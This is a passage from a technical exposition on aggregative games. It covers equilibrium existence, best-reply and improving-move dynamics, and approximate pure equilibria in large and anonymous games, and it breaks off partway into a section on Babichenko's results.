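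Player 1 chooses zero if the second coordinate of the sum is 1, player 2 if the third is 1, and player 3 if the first is 1. Otherwise each chooses the nonzero vector. All three replies fall as the sum rises, but there is no equilibrium. The coordinates show who is active, so each player can respond to one neighbour and ignore the other, as Ann, Bob and Carol do.

If best replies rise with a sum of vectors, Tarski's theorem still gives an equilibrium when the strategy sets have a suitable order structure, but best replies may cycle. Kukushkin concluded that partially ordered aggregates "seem hopeless". Other aggregates take totally ordered values whose order real numbers can't represent, such as pairs ranked by their first coordinate and then by their second. Kukushkin thought a potential might exist for these but knew of very few results.

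### Weaker continuity and open limits

Jensen's theorem assumes that best replies have closed graphs. Kukushkin's 2015 theorem drops that assumption for all of Jensen's aggregates. It uses the same three-stage ranking of profiles as for sums, with D_i in the integral. The functions g, σ_i and F_i must still be continuous, as must the derivative of F_i with respect to σ_i. Because closed graphs are no longer required, the owners of the parking lots could follow fixed rules for breaking ties, as the firms in the licence game could.

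Kukushkin's theorem also lets a strategy be a vector or a continuous function, as long as the others' strategies reduce to one number. For example, an owner might choose drainage and signs as well as lighting. The 2005 paper already allowed such private decisions, but stated that the method fails if one of them has a second effect on the other players, as prices would.

Best replies may not exist, for example when a firm wants to undercut a rival's price by as little as possible. Kukushkin (2017), in *Better response dynamics and Nash equilibrium in discontinuous games*, extended the existence result to some games of this kind with Jensen's aggregates. The proof replaces the game with a finite one and relies on a condition adapted from Reny. In its basic form, the condition requires that each profile that isn't an equilibrium have a finite list of deviations such that, at every nearby profile,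 some player gains from one of them. Every equilibrium of a suitably chosen finite game then lies close to an equilibrium of the original.

In 2015 Kukushkin called it plausible that Jensen's conditions describe the most general aggregates for which the construction works, but he gave no proof, and nobody else seems to have given one. Even if he is right, other methods can handle aggregates outside these conditions, such as the maximum. Kukushkin had also noted in 2005 that Novshek's construction covers some finite games for which the integral fails.

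## When best-reply dynamics reach an exact equilibrium

Suppose the three Cournot firms, with no licence fee, start from zero output and take turns to best-reply. Firm 1 has no active rivals yet, so it produces 1/2. Firm 2 then produces 1/4, and firm 3 produces 1/8. In the second round, firm 1 cuts its output to 5/16, firm 2 moves to 9/32 and firm 3 to 13/64. Over further rounds, the outputs approach the equilibrium of 1/4 each. The exact potential P rises from 0 to about 0.328 after the first round and 0.370 after the second, and approaches its maximum of 0.375.

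We can also use P to show why the outputs converge. With the rivals' outputs fixed, P is a parabola in a firm's own output, and a move to the best reply raises P by the square of the change in output. Firm 1's first move, for instance, raises P by 1/4. P never exceeds 0.375, so the squares of all the changes add up to at most 0.375, and the changes must shrink towards zero. A firm that hardly changes its output on its turn was already close to its best reply, so all three firms end up close to their best replies, which happens only when each output is near 1/4.

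### Replying at the same time

If all three firms reply at once, starting from zero, each produces 1/2. The other two firms' output then totals 1, so each firm shuts down, and the firms keep alternating between (0, 0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). P is 0 at both profiles. A single firm moving alone from 0 to 1/2 would raise P by 1/4. When all three move together, these gains add up to 3/4, but the three pair products in P also total 3/4 and cancel them. The definition of a potential covers only changes in one player's strategy, so P need not rise when several players move at once.

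Changing the starting point doesn't help unless the total is already 3/4. When all three firms reply at once, a total of X becomes 3/2 − X and then X again in the next round, so it alternates forever. With two firms, the total converges to 2/3. With four, its distance from the equilibrium total grows by half in each round until some firms shut down.

Simultaneous best replies can also fail to converge under strategic complements. Two players who each want to match the other, and who start at 0 and 1, will swap numbers forever. But if the three partners in the joint project all start with no effort, their efforts rise together from 0 to 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16, and approach the equilibrium of 1/2.

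Firms that move simultaneously may still converge if they adjust more cautiously. *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games* (Dindoš and Mezzetti, 2006) reviews two such results for Cournot markets. Al-Nowaihi and Levine (1985) showed that firms that adjust continuously towards decreasing best replies converge if there are at most five of them, and that earlier claims of convergence for any number of firms were wrong. Thorlund-Petersen (1990) proved that any number of firms converge if each replies to the average of its rivals' past total outputs. In the three-firm game, firms that start from zero and follow this rule produce 1/2, then 1/4, and stay there.

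### Finitely many strategies

*Best response dynamics in finite games with additive aggregation* (Kukushkin, 2004) proves that best replies can't cycle in finite games where strategies are numbers and each player responds only to the sum of the others' strategies. Payoffs must also satisfy one of three single crossing conditions, which restrict how a player's preference between a higher and a lower strategy can change as the others' total rises. Without cycles, best replies reach an equilibrium whatever the order of moves, as long as players who could gain eventually get a turn. The order can affect which equilibrium they reach. If the three firms with one plant each all start idle, the first two to move run their plants and the third stays idle.

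The result covers only moves to best replies. Suppose the pursuer and the evader each choose 0, 1 or staying at home, and each likes staying at home best whatever the other does. This game is aggregative because it has only two players. If they move to best replies, both are at home after two moves. But if each considers only switching between 0 and 1, the evader gains by moving away and the pursuer gains by following, so they can cycle forever even though every move is an improvement.

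### A continuum of strategies

With a continuum of strategies, players may come ever closer to an equilibrium without arriving, so any convergence theorem has to be about limits. Jensen's Theorem 2 is a result of this kind for players who move in turn. It depends on two definitions:

- A path of best replies is admissible if nobody has to wait too long. There must be some number T such that any T consecutive turns include at least one for every player.
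- An indifference path is a sequence of turns, with at least one for every player, in which somebody changes strategy but nobody gains. Each change swaps one best reply for another that is equally good.

Roughly, if the game has a continuous best-reply potential P, compact strategy sets, best replies with closed graphs, and no indifference paths, then an admissible path approaches the set of equilibria. In particular, the theorem applies when every best reply is unique.

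To see why, take an admissible path. After everyone has moved once, every strategy in play is a best reply to something, so each further move raises P, even without the bonus. P is bounded, so it converges to some value P*. The strategy sets are compact, so the path keeps returning close to some profile y. For a suitable choice of returns, the T turns after each return converge to a limiting sequence of T turns that starts at y. Because best replies have closed graphs, every player who takes a turn in the limiting sequence ends up at a best reply. Because P is continuous, it equals P* throughout the sequence. A player who gained from a move would have raised P, so nobody gains. If anyone changed strategy, the sequence would be an indifference path, which the theorem rules out. So everyone has a turn at y and keeps the same strategy, which makes y an equilibrium.

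Kukushkin notes that Jensen's proof that a potential exists needed stronger topological assumptions than the paper stated. Jensen acknowledged this in 2012 but still conjectured that the result was true as stated.

The licence game has ties but no indifference paths. A firm has two best replies, 0 and 0.3, only when its rivals produce exactly 0.4 in total. Active firms produce at least 0.3 each, so the 0.4 must come from a single rival. That rival faces a total of 0 or 0.3, to which its best replies are 0.5 and 0.35 respectively, and it would gain by changing its output on its turn. Firms that take turns therefore converge to one of the game's six equilibria.

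The order of moves can again decide which equilibrium the dynamics lead to. Suppose firm 1 produces 0.3 and the others are idle. If firm 1 moves first, it raises its output to 1/2 and keeps the other two out. If firm 2 moves first, it enters with an output of 0.35, firm 3 stays out, and the outputs of firms 1 and 2 approach 1/3 each.

### A path that follows its ties

Kukushkin uses a game based on an example by Michael Powell to show the limits of such theorems. In this game, players who take turns in a fixed order can keep switching between choices that give them equal payoffs and never reach an equilibrium. Three players choose numbers from −2 to 2, and s_i is the sum of the choices of the players other than i. Player i's payoff is x_i·s_i, minus the square of any amount by which x_i lies outside the range from −1 to 1. The best reply is 1 + s_i/2 if s_i is positive and −1 + s_i/2 if it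 is negative, capped at 2 and −2. If s_i is zero, every number from −1 to 1 is a best reply. Best replies rise with s_i, and the game has an exact potential, which is the sum of the pair products minus the three penalties.

Suppose the players start at (−1.08, 1.04, −1.02). The other two players' actions sum to 0.02, so player 1 moves to 1.01. Player 2 then faces a sum of −0.01 and moves to −1.005, and player 3 faces 0.005 and moves to 1.0025. After three more turns they are at about (−1.001, 1.001, −1.000). The signs match those of the starting profile, but each number is 64 times closer to −1 or 1. Play keeps cycling around six corners of a cube, getting closer to them over time.

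None of the six corners is an equilibrium. At (−1, 1, −1), player 2 faces a total of −2 and would gain 5 by moving to −2. But player 1 moves first, faces a total of almost zero, and changes the sign of its action, so player 2 then also faces a total of almost zero. At each corner, one player could gain a lot by moving, but no longer can when that player's turn comes. The potential rises with every move and approaches −1, while at the equilibrium (2, 2, 2) it is 9.

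The pattern would break if the player with the large gain moved at once, because the others would soon follow to the same side. Kukushkin proved more generally that if best replies have closed graphs and the potential is continuous, then from any starting point some path of best replies converges to the set of equilibria. Choosing each move to raise the potential as much as possible gives such a path.

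Unique best replies rule out indifference paths, but how long players wait between turns still matters. Kukushkin showed that if every player always gets another turn eventually, but there is no limit on the wait, a path of unique best replies converges when there are two players. With three players, it comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium again and again, but may also keep returning near profiles that aren't equilibria. With four or more, it may not come close to any equilibrium.

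### Taking the limit twice

The limit argument also fails if best replies don't have closed graphs. Kukushkin's 2005 paper gives a game in which two players choose numbers from 0 to 1 and both best replies are unique and never rise. The only equilibrium is (1, 0). Starting from (0, 1), the players move as follows:

(0, 1) → (1/4, 1) → (1/4, 3/4) → (3/8, 3/4) → (3/8, 5/8) → …

Each player goes halfway towards 1/2 at every turn after the first, so the path approaches (1/2, 1/2). But there player 2's best reply is 1/4, although the best replies to numbers just below 1/2 are close to 1/2. If the players were somehow at (1/2, 1/2), they would set off again:

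(1/2, 1/2) → (1/2, 1/4) → (3/4, 1/4) → (3/4, 1/8) → (7/8, 1/8) → …

This second path approaches (1, 0). To reach the equilibrium, the players would have to make infinitely many moves, jump to the limit, and then make infinitely many more. Kukushkin can use the same method to build games that need any countable ordinal number of steps and limits.

After the first move, P stays at 1/2 all the way to (1, 0). Kukushkin's ranking of profiles, however, rises along both stretches and at the jump to the limit, so the players can never return to an earlier profile. Kukushkin calls this "transfinite convergence". It is of little use to players who can make only finitely many moves, because they would stay near (1/2, 1/2), far from the equilibrium.

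On the first path, the next player's gain from moving shrinks towards zero, so the path passes through ε-equilibria for every positive ε. Its limit, (1/2, 1/2), isn't an equilibrium, because the payoffs are discontinuous there and player 2's regret jumps to 1/4.

### Random moves to better replies

Dindoš and Mezzetti study players who know too little to find a best reply. In each period, one randomly chosen player tries a random strategy and keeps it only if it raises the player's payoff. The players don't need to know the others' strategies or even their own payoff functions.

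Dindoš and Mezzetti assume that each strategy set is an interval and that payoffs are twice continuously differentiable and strictly quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. A further condition keeps the slope of every best reply above −1, so that no player cuts back by as much as the others add. In a Cournot market, this condition means that the gap between price and marginal cost narrows as a firm produces more, which rules out the licence fee and other strong economies of scale.

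Play then converges to an equilibrium with probability one, apart from borderline cases, if at each stable equilibrium the best replies either all rise or all fall. Stability here refers to a process in which each player's strategy x_i moves continuously towards the backward reply b_i(X). The condition is local, so strategies can be complements at one equilibrium and substitutes at another, and best replies are unrestricted away from the equilibria.

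The proof first adds up the players' adjustments in the continuous process, which gives an equation involving only the total X. The total changes at a rate equal to the sum of the b_i(X) minus X, which in the three-firm game is 3 − 4X for totals between 1/2 and 1. A single number that follows such an equation can't oscillate, so the total converges, and the strategies converge with it. The proof then uses the fact that random improving moves have a positive chance of following this process closely, so they eventually bring the players close to a stable equilibrium.

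The second stage shows that play stays there and converges, and here the signs matter. One way to see why is to use the potential built from best replies. Close to an equilibrium, payoffs are almost parabolas, so a move is an improvement if it brings the player closer to the best reply. If all replies rise or all fall, the potential is almost a parabola in each x_i with its peak at the same best reply, so improving moves raise it too. With substitutes, the potential has a maximum at the equilibrium if the slopes are between −1 and 0. With complements, it has one if the slopes of the backward replies add up to less than 1, which is also the condition for stability in the continuous process.

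If one player's reply rises and another's falls, no such potential exists, and Dindoš and Mezzetti show that convergence can fail. In their example, which resembles the chase, two players choose numbers from −2 to 2, and each player's loss grows with the distance from their best reply. Near zero, player 1's best reply is −β_1·x_2 and player 2's is β_2·x_1, where β_1 and β_2 are positive constants. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), and the continuous process always converges to it when β_1 is below 1. But for any β_1, random improving moves almost never converge to it if β_2 is large enough.

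Suppose that β_2 is 100, player 1 is at 0.001 and player 2 is at 0. Player 2's best reply is 0.1, and any number between 0 and 0.2 is an improvement. Most of these are much farther from the equilibrium than either player was before. Player 1 then has a reason to move far in the other direction. The proof uses a quantity that tracks the distance from the equilibrium. At each stage, this quantity grows by a large factor with probability above 1/4, and shrinks to a fraction ε of its size or less with probability below ε². Play keeps returning near the equilibrium and leaving again, and it visits every region of positive area infinitely often.

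Players seem able to reach an exact equilibrium if they choose from a fine grid that includes the equilibrium strategies. Dindoš and Mezzetti prove that random improving moves then reach, in finite time, an equilibrium of the grid game that is close to an equilibrium of the original game, whatever the signs of the slopes. In their example, however, the players reach the equilibrium only by chance, and the average time this takes grows without limit as the grid becomes finer.

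### Improving moves when there is no best reply

Dindoš and Mezzetti rely on smooth payoffs. Kukushkin's paper on discontinuous games proved that equilibria exist for Jensen's aggregates even when some best replies don't. It also shows that, from any starting point, players can get as close as they like to an equilibrium through a finite sequence of improving moves, though they may have to avoid other improving moves that don't bring them near one.

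One of Kukushkin's examples of price competition shows that the guarantee can't always be strengthened to reaching a particular equilibrium. Firm 1 has no costs, and firm 2 has a unit cost of 1 and never charges less than that. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, and the firms split the market if their prices are equal. Firm 1 would charge 1 if it had the market to itself. The equilibria are the profiles where firm 1 charges 1 and firm 2 charges more than 1.

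Suppose firm 2 charges exactly 1 and firm 1 charges less. Firm 2 can't gain by changing its price. Firm 1 has no best reply, because its profit rises as its price approaches 1 but falls by half when the prices are equal. As firm 1 keeps raising its price towards 1, the profile approaches (1, 1). This limit isn't an equilibrium, but there are equilibria arbitrarily close to it, with firm 2's price just above 1.

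(This market belongs to a different class in the paper, games in which improving moves can't cycle, but the guarantee is the same.)

Complements alone don't provide such a guarantee. In another of Kukushkin's examples, three players choose 0 or 1, and each is indifferent when the other two agree. When they disagree, player 1 wants to match player 3, player 2 wants to match player 1, and player 3 wants to match player 2. There are two equilibria, in which all three choose the same number. From any other profile, exactly one player can gain by moving, and these moves lead round a cycle of six profiles for ever:

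(1, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 1) → (0, 0, 1) → (1, 0, 1) → (1, 0, 0).

Tarski's theorem shows that the game has an equilibrium, but the players can't reach one through improving moves. The game isn't aggregative, because each player follows one particular opponent.

### How rare convergence is in other games

The role of these assumptions is easier to judge by comparison with games that have no structure. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies how often best replies reach a pure equilibrium when every payoff is drawn independently at random. As such games get larger, the share with at least one pure equilibrium approaches about 63%.

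When more than two players take turns in a fixed cyclic order, the chance of reaching an equilibrium tends to zero as the number of players or strategies grows. The players soon meet a situation they have met before, give the same reply as last time, and are caught in a cycle. The chance depends mainly on q, the smallest number of combinations of opponents' strategies that any player can face. With n players, it lies between 1/(4√(n·q)) and 6n·√(log q)/√q. For ten players with ten strategies each, q is a billion, and the chance is below 1%.

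A random order of moves makes a great difference. Amiet, Collevecchio, Scarsini and Zhong proved in 2021 that if each player has two strategies, the chance of reaching an equilibrium in games that have one tends to 1 as the number of players grows. Heinrich and colleagues conjecture that this also holds with more strategies if there are at least three players, and their simulations support this. With two players the order makes no difference, because a player who moves twice in a row doesn't change strategy the second time. If each has m strategies, the chance is about √(π/m) when m is large, or roughly 18% when m = 100.

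In finite potential games, the order in which players move doesn't affect whether they reach an equilibrium, but it can affect how quickly they do. Heinrich and colleagues cite work by Durand and Gaujal showing that a fixed order, which nearly always fails in large random games, is on average the fastest in potential games. When payoffs are drawn independently, large games almost never have a common aggregate or monotone replies, so Kukushkin's theorem for finite games applies to a vanishing share of all games. That share includes Cournot markets and shared projects because their players respond to a single total.

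## Approximate equilibria when no player matters much

Most of the existence results for exact equilibria require that all players' best replies rise with the others' total, or that all fall. If some players' best replies rise and others' fall, a game can lack a pure equilibrium however many players it has. But when there are many players and each has little effect on the average, there is a strategy profile from which no player can gain much by deviating.

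### A thousand players and no equilibrium

Suppose each of 1,001 people chooses x_i = 0 or 1, and let a be the average choice. Of these people, 500 are conformists with payoff x_i(a − 1/2), and 501 are contrarians with payoff −x_i(a − 1/2). Choosing 0 always earns 0. Choosing 1 earns a conformist a positive payoff if more than half of the players choose 1, and a contrarian a positive payoff if fewer than half do. The number of players who choose 1, X, is never exactly half, because half of 1,001 is 500.5.

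No value of X is consistent with a pure equilibrium:

- If X is 501 or more, any contrarian who chooses 1 has a negative payoff and would rather choose 0. All the contrarians would therefore have to choose 0, but then X could be at most 500.
- If X is 499 or less, a contrarian who chooses 0 could switch to 1, which would bring the total to at most 500 and earn a positive payoff. All the contrarians would therefore have to choose 1, but then X would be at least 501.
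- If X is 500, a conformist who chooses 1 earns −1/2002 and would rather choose 0. A conformist who chooses 0 could bring the total to 501 by switching, and earn 1/2002. Every conformist therefore wants to switch.

Letting people choose any number from 0 to 1 doesn't create a pure equilibrium. A conformist's payoff is then convex in x_i, so conformists still choose only 0 or 1, and the same argument with slightly different cut-offs (500.5 and 499.5) rules out every total.

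Suppose all the conformists choose 1 and all the contrarians choose 0. Each conformist could gain 1/2002 by switching to 0. A contrarian who switched to 1 would bring the total to 501 and lose 1/2002. The largest regret is therefore 1/2002, or about 0.0005, while payoffs range from about −1/2 to 1/2. No profile has a smaller largest regret, because in each of the three cases some player could gain at least 1/2002.

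### Replying to a fixed average

A similar profile exists in any large game where each player chooses from a closed subset of [0, 1] and has a payoff u_i(x_i, a) that is λ-Lipschitz in a. The payoff may jump as x_i changes, provided it takes the higher value at the jump, as it does with a licence fee.

The proof starts by letting players treat the average as a number a that their own choice can't affect. For each a, every player has a lowest and a highest best choice. L(a) is the average of the lowest choices, and H(a) is the average of the highest. In the game with 1,001 players, only the contrarians choose 1 when a is below 1/2, so L and H are both 501/1001. When a is above 1/2, only the conformists choose 1, so L and H are both 500/1001. At exactly 1/2 everyone is indifferent, so L is 0 and H is 1.

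Next, we plot the vertical segment from L(a) to H(a) for every a. A player's best choice can jump as a changes, but payoffs change continuously with a, so at the jump the player is indifferent between the two ends. The segment there covers the gap, so together the segments form an unbroken band. The band starts on or above the diagonal at a = 0 and ends on or below it at a = 1, so it meets the diagonal at some a*, where L(a*) ≤ a* ≤ H(a*). This is Kakutani's theorem in one dimension. The players may be unable to produce the average a*, because filling the gaps added choices that no player would make.

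They can come close, though. If every player begins at their lowest best choice against a* and they switch one at a time to their highest, the average starts at or below a*, ends at or above it, and rises by at most 1/n with each switch. Two successive averages must therefore lie on either side of a*, at most 1/n apart, so the nearer one is within 1/(2n) of a*.

At that profile every player has a best choice against a*, though the true average a is slightly different. The difference lowers a player's payoff by at most λ/(2n). If the player deviates to some other strategy y, the average moves by at most another 1/n, so it ends up within 3/(2n) of a*, and y earns at most 3λ/(2n) more than it would against a*. Since y is no better than the player's own choice against a*, the gain from deviating is at most

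λ/(2n) + 3λ/(2n) = 2λ/n.

In the game with 1,001 players, λ is 1 and a* is 1/2. The one-by-one moves pass through a profile where exactly 500 players choose 1. The bound is 2/1001, four times the smallest regret of any profile. For any odd number of players n, the smallest regret in this game is λ/(2n), so no proof could reduce the general bound by more than a factor of four.

The argument doesn't need monotone best replies, quasi-concave payoffs or convex strategy sets, and the bound is the same whether players have two strategies or a continuum. But the bound is of little use in small games. In the three-firm market with a licence fee, it is 0.5, which is more than any firm could earn.

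*Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence* (Kearns and Mansour 2013, first published in 2002) contains a closely related result. Players have two actions, and payoffs depend on a summary of everyone's actions, which need not be an average or even linear. Kearns and Mansour divide the range of the summary into short intervals, look for the place where the replies cross the diagonal, and then switch players one by one, as above. If no player can change the summary by more than τ and no payoff has a slope above ρ, this gives a pure profile with a regret of at most 3τρ + ε. Finding it takes time polynomial in n, ρ and 1/ε.

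### The cost of ignoring one's own influence

A best reply to the others' strategies takes into account that the player's own choice moves the average, while a reply to a fixed average does not. Cummings, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*, call the second kind an "aggregative best response". They show that a player who uses one kind of reply in place of the other loses at most the effect of one player's move on a payoff, which is λ/n here. They also show that a player who replies to a slightly wrong aggregate loses at most twice the effect of the error, which here is 2 × λ/(2n). The two bounds add up to 2λ/n.

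Cournot competition shows the difference. Let the market grow with the number of firms, so that the price is always 1 − 3a, which is 1 − X with three firms. A firm that treats the average as fixed also treats the price as fixed, so it would produce as much as it could at any positive price and nothing at a negative one. The only consistent price is therefore zero, with an average output of 1/3. If every firm produces 1/3, a firm that accounts for its own effect on the price would cut its output to 1/6. This would raise the price to 1/(2n) and earn the firm 1/(12n) instead of zero, a gain of about 0.028 with three firms and less than 0.0001 with a thousand.

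Traffic researchers use the term Wardrop equilibrium for a profile in which no player can gain by changing strategy if the average is held fixed. Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, extended the idea to general aggregative games in which each player's strategy can be a vector. They bound the distance between Nash and Wardrop equilibrium strategies by a quantity that shrinks as the number of players grows. In the Cournot market, each firm produces n/(3(n + 1)) at the Nash equilibrium and 1/3 at the Wardrop equilibrium, a difference of 1/(3(n + 1)).

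Small regret is easier to guarantee than closeness to an exact equilibrium. According to *Distributed control and game design* (2019), every Wardrop equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium under minimal assumptions, but bounding its distance from a Nash equilibrium requires a further condition on how marginal costs vary across profiles. In the game of conformists and contrarians, no profile is close to an exact equilibrium because none exists. The game has no Wardrop equilibrium either, because 501 people want to choose 1 if a is below 1/2, and only 500 do if it is above 1/2.

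### Many gaps add up to almost none

Moving players one by one works because a sum of many sets with gaps has only small gaps. Suppose each of n players has a set of available vectors with q coordinates, and we fill the gaps in each set by adding every weighted average of its vectors. Then, by the Shapley–Folkman lemma, the players can reach any total available from the filled sets with at most q players using added vectors and everyone else using a vector from their original set.

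When each person's options are 0 and 1, the total has one coordinate, so q is 1. To reach a total of 500.5 with 1,001 people, 500 can choose 1, 500 can choose 0, and only one has to choose 1/2. Rounding that choice up or down changes the total by 1/2. With q coordinates, at most q players need rounding however large n is, so the error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The economist Ross Starr published this result, the Shapley–Folkman lemma, in 1969 and used it to find near-equilibria in large economies whose consumers have non-convex preferences.

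### Non-convex games with many players

Liu, Oudjane and Wan (2022), in *Approximate Nash equilibria in large non-convex aggregative games*, use the lemma for games where each player chooses a vector and wants to minimise a cost. Before averaging, a matrix A_j may convert player j's action into a contribution to an aggregate with q coordinates. They assume that:

- Each player's set of actions is closed and bounded, but not necessarily convex.
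- A cost may jump as the player's own action changes, as long as it takes the lower value at the jump.
- If the aggregate changes by a distance d, no cost changes by more than H·d^γ, for some positive constants H and γ. This is the Lipschitz condition when γ = 1, and a weaker one for small changes when γ is less than 1.

Let M bound the size of the matrices and Δ the distance between any two actions of the same player. The game then has a pure ε-equilibrium with

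ε = 2H·((√q + 1)·M·Δ/n)^γ.

The error therefore falls like 1/n^γ. If γ = 1/2, halving the error takes four times as many players. For an ordinary average of numbers in [0, 1] with γ = 1, the formula gives 4H/n, twice the bound from the one-dimensional argument.

The proof allows for each player's influence on the aggregate. It replaces the game with a convexified one, in which a player can also choose any weighted average of real actions, at the lowest average cost of any mixture that produces it. In the licence game, a firm whose rivals produce 0.4 earns zero by producing either 0 or 0.3 and makes a loss in between. In the convexified game, an output of 0.15 also earns zero, because it is an equal mixture of the two. The convexified game has an exact equilibrium, and every real action in a player's mixture there is a best reply to the others. By the Shapley–Folkman lemma, we can then choose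 one of these actions for each player so that the aggregate hardly changes.

Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for a class of congestion games in which each player pays a price for each resource, and the price never falls as average use rises. Each player can also have a private cost of almost any shape and a further cost that depends on average use. Players take turns. On each turn, a coordinator tells one player the current prices, and that player updates their choice in the convexified game without learning any particular opponent's choice. As with the three-firm market, the convergence proof bounds the sum of the squares of all the moves.

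The method finds a pure profile of the original game with regret of order 1/n after order n³ rounds, or regret of order 1/√n after about n² rounds. The last step, choosing actual actions that nearly reproduce the aggregate, is hard in general. Players can skip it by each drawing an action at random from their own mixture, but the equilibrium is then in mixed strategies and the error is of order 1/√n.

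They tested the algorithm on electric cars charging at home overnight. Each driver arrives between 5 and 7 pm with a partly charged 40 kWh battery, charges at either 3.7 or 7 kW until the battery has enough energy, and leaves between 7 and 9 am. The prices of peak and off-peak electricity each rise with drivers' total use in those hours, and every driver would prefer to charge fast. The action sets are non-convex because drivers have only two charging rates.

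Liu and colleagues simulated fifty random cases for each number of drivers, from 2 to 32,768, and measured regret relative to the gap between a driver's best and worst options. Regret fell with each round until it leveled off, and it leveled off at a lower value with more drivers. With a fixed number of rounds, adding drivers first reduced regret but could then increase it, because a larger group needs more rounds.

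### Games without a small aggregate

Deligkas, Fearnley and Spirakis (2015) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity and Approximate Equilibria* that Lipschitz payoffs alone don't guarantee approximate equilibria in games with continuous strategies. In the chase between the pursuer and the evader, payoffs are Lipschitz, but each player has a large influence on the other, and at every profile one of them could gain at least 1/8.

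Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, asked how small each player's influence must be to guarantee an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies when there is no aggregate. Let δ be the most that one opponent's change of strategy can alter a player's payoff. If payoffs depend on an average of numbers in [0, 1], δ is at most λ/n. In any game, suppose all players switch at once from some profile to best replies to it. For each player, the opponents' switches change the payoff to any given strategy by less than nδ, so no regret at the new profile exceeds 2nδ. For the conformists and contrarians, 2nδ is 2, so the bound is useless, because nobody there can gain more than about 1/2.

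Their main theorem is much stronger. If every player has at most m strategies, some pure profile has a regret of at most

δ·√(8n·log(2mn)).

The proof begins with a mixed equilibrium, which Nash's theorem provides, and draws one strategy for each player from it. A payoff that depends only slightly on each of many independent choices is very likely to be close to its expected value. With positive probability, this holds for every player and every strategy at once, and then no player can gain much by switching from the strategy they drew. The economist Ehud Kalai had introduced this idea as "self-purification" for games where players care only about how many others choose each strategy.

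In the game with 1,001 players, everyone choosing 1 with probability 0.4995 is a mixed equilibrium. The number who choose 1 then typically differs from 500 by about 16, so some player could gain about 0.016 by switching. This is about thirty times the regret of the profile where all the conformists choose 1 and all the contrarians choose 0. When players randomize, the error in the total is of order √n, while moving players one by one keeps it below 1.

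Without a small aggregate, though, the √n is almost unavoidable. Azrieli and Shmaya show that for large even n there are games with two strategies per player, payoffs between −1 and 1, and δ at most 60/√n in which, at every pure profile, some player can gain more than 1/3 by switching strategies. Such a game can be pictured as a square array of lights, where half the players control rows and half control columns. Each player can flip every light in their own row or column. Row players want more lights on than off in their row, and column players want the opposite in their column.

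For some starting patterns, more than a third of the columns will be badly unbalanced whatever the row players do. A random pattern has this property with positive probability, which proves that such patterns exist. The column players can turn each imbalance in their favour, so as a group they do well. Before payoffs are capped at 1 and −1, the row players lose whatever the column players win, so at least one row player must be doing badly and would gain by flipping. Every row player cares about a different combination of columns, so no short list of totals can summarise the game.

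The number of strategies also matters. Azrieli and Shmaya construct games with 2^(n/2) strategies per player and δ = 1/n in which every pure profile has a regret above 1/8. Each player in effect plays a separate game of matching pennies against every member of an opposing group. But when the aggregate is a single average, a regret of 2λ/n is possible even if players have infinitely many strategies. When approximate equilibria exist in general Lipschitz games, finding one can be as hard as finding a mixed equilibrium of an arbitrary game, according to *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2022).

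### Anonymous games

In an anonymous game, all players have the same m strategies, and each cares only about their own choice and how many others choose each strategy, so the aggregate is a list of m counts. *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2007) gives the example of researchers deciding whether to attend a conference. One may prefer a meeting of 200 people to a crowd of 1,000 or a workshop of 20, while another has the opposite tastes, so best replies need not be monotone.

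They proved that such a game has a pure profile with regret of order m²·δ, and conjectured that m² could be replaced by m. Their proof maps each list of counts to the counts that result when everyone best-replies to it, and interpolates between whole numbers to make the map continuous. Brouwer's theorem then gives a fixed point. Hall's marriage theorem, a result about matching people to options, shows which players to switch so that the counts come close to the fixed point.

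Azrieli and Shmaya confirmed the conjecture with a bound of 2mδ. They let players mix, but calculate each payoff as if the others' expected counts were the actual ones. By the Shapley–Folkman lemma, all but m − 1 players can then switch to a single strategy from their mixture without changing the total counts, and rounding the remaining players' mixtures changes the counts only slightly. Unlike the bound for general games, 2mδ doesn't grow with n. *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) used this result in an algorithm for general anonymous games, by having every player choose each strategy with at least a small probability.

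Drawing strategies at random can fail to produce a good pure profile in an anonymous game even when one exists. In an example from Azrieli and Shmaya, the residents of a town choose between staying at home, for a payoff of about 1/2, and going to the only restaurant, which they like when close to half the town is there. It is an equilibrium for everyone to decide by tossing a fair coin. But in a large town, the coin tosses rarely produce a pure profile with a regret of at most 1/4, because that requires either that nobody goes or that attendance falls in one of two narrow ranges where eating out pays about as much as staying in.

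For the conformists and contrarians, who are playing an anonymous game with m = 2 and δ = 1/1001, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | What payoffs may depend on | Guaranteed regret | With 1,001 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azrieli and Shmaya, everyone replies at once | Anything | 2nδ | 2 |
| Azrieli and Shmaya, random draws | Anything, with m strategies each | δ·√(8n·log(2mn)) | 0.26 |
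| Daskalakis and Papadimitriou | Counts of m strategies | Order m²·δ | 0.030 |
| Azrieli and Shmaya, rounding the counts | Counts of m strategies | 2mδ | 0.004 |
| Replying to a fixed average | The average | 2λ/n | 0.002 |

The smallest regret of any profile in this game is 0.0005. Players with two strategies can also find a profile with a small regret on their own. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) cites a best-reply process, due to Yakov Babichenko, that does this in on the order of n·log n steps.

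## How fast best-reply dynamics reach an approximate equilibrium

A large aggregative game always has a profile at which nobody can gain much by switching strategies, but the proofs rely on an outsider who knows every payoff and assigns the strategies. Yakov Babichenko showed that players can quickly reach such a profile on their own by replying one at a time to current play.

### Babichenko's two theorems

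The first result comes from Babichenko (2013), in *Best-reply dynamics in large binary-choice anonymous games*, part of a doctoral thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It covers anonymous games in which each of n players has two actions and little influence on anyone else's payoff. Babichenko constructs a best-reply dynamic for these games with two properties:

- It reaches an approximate equilibrium in at most c·n·log n steps, for some constant c.
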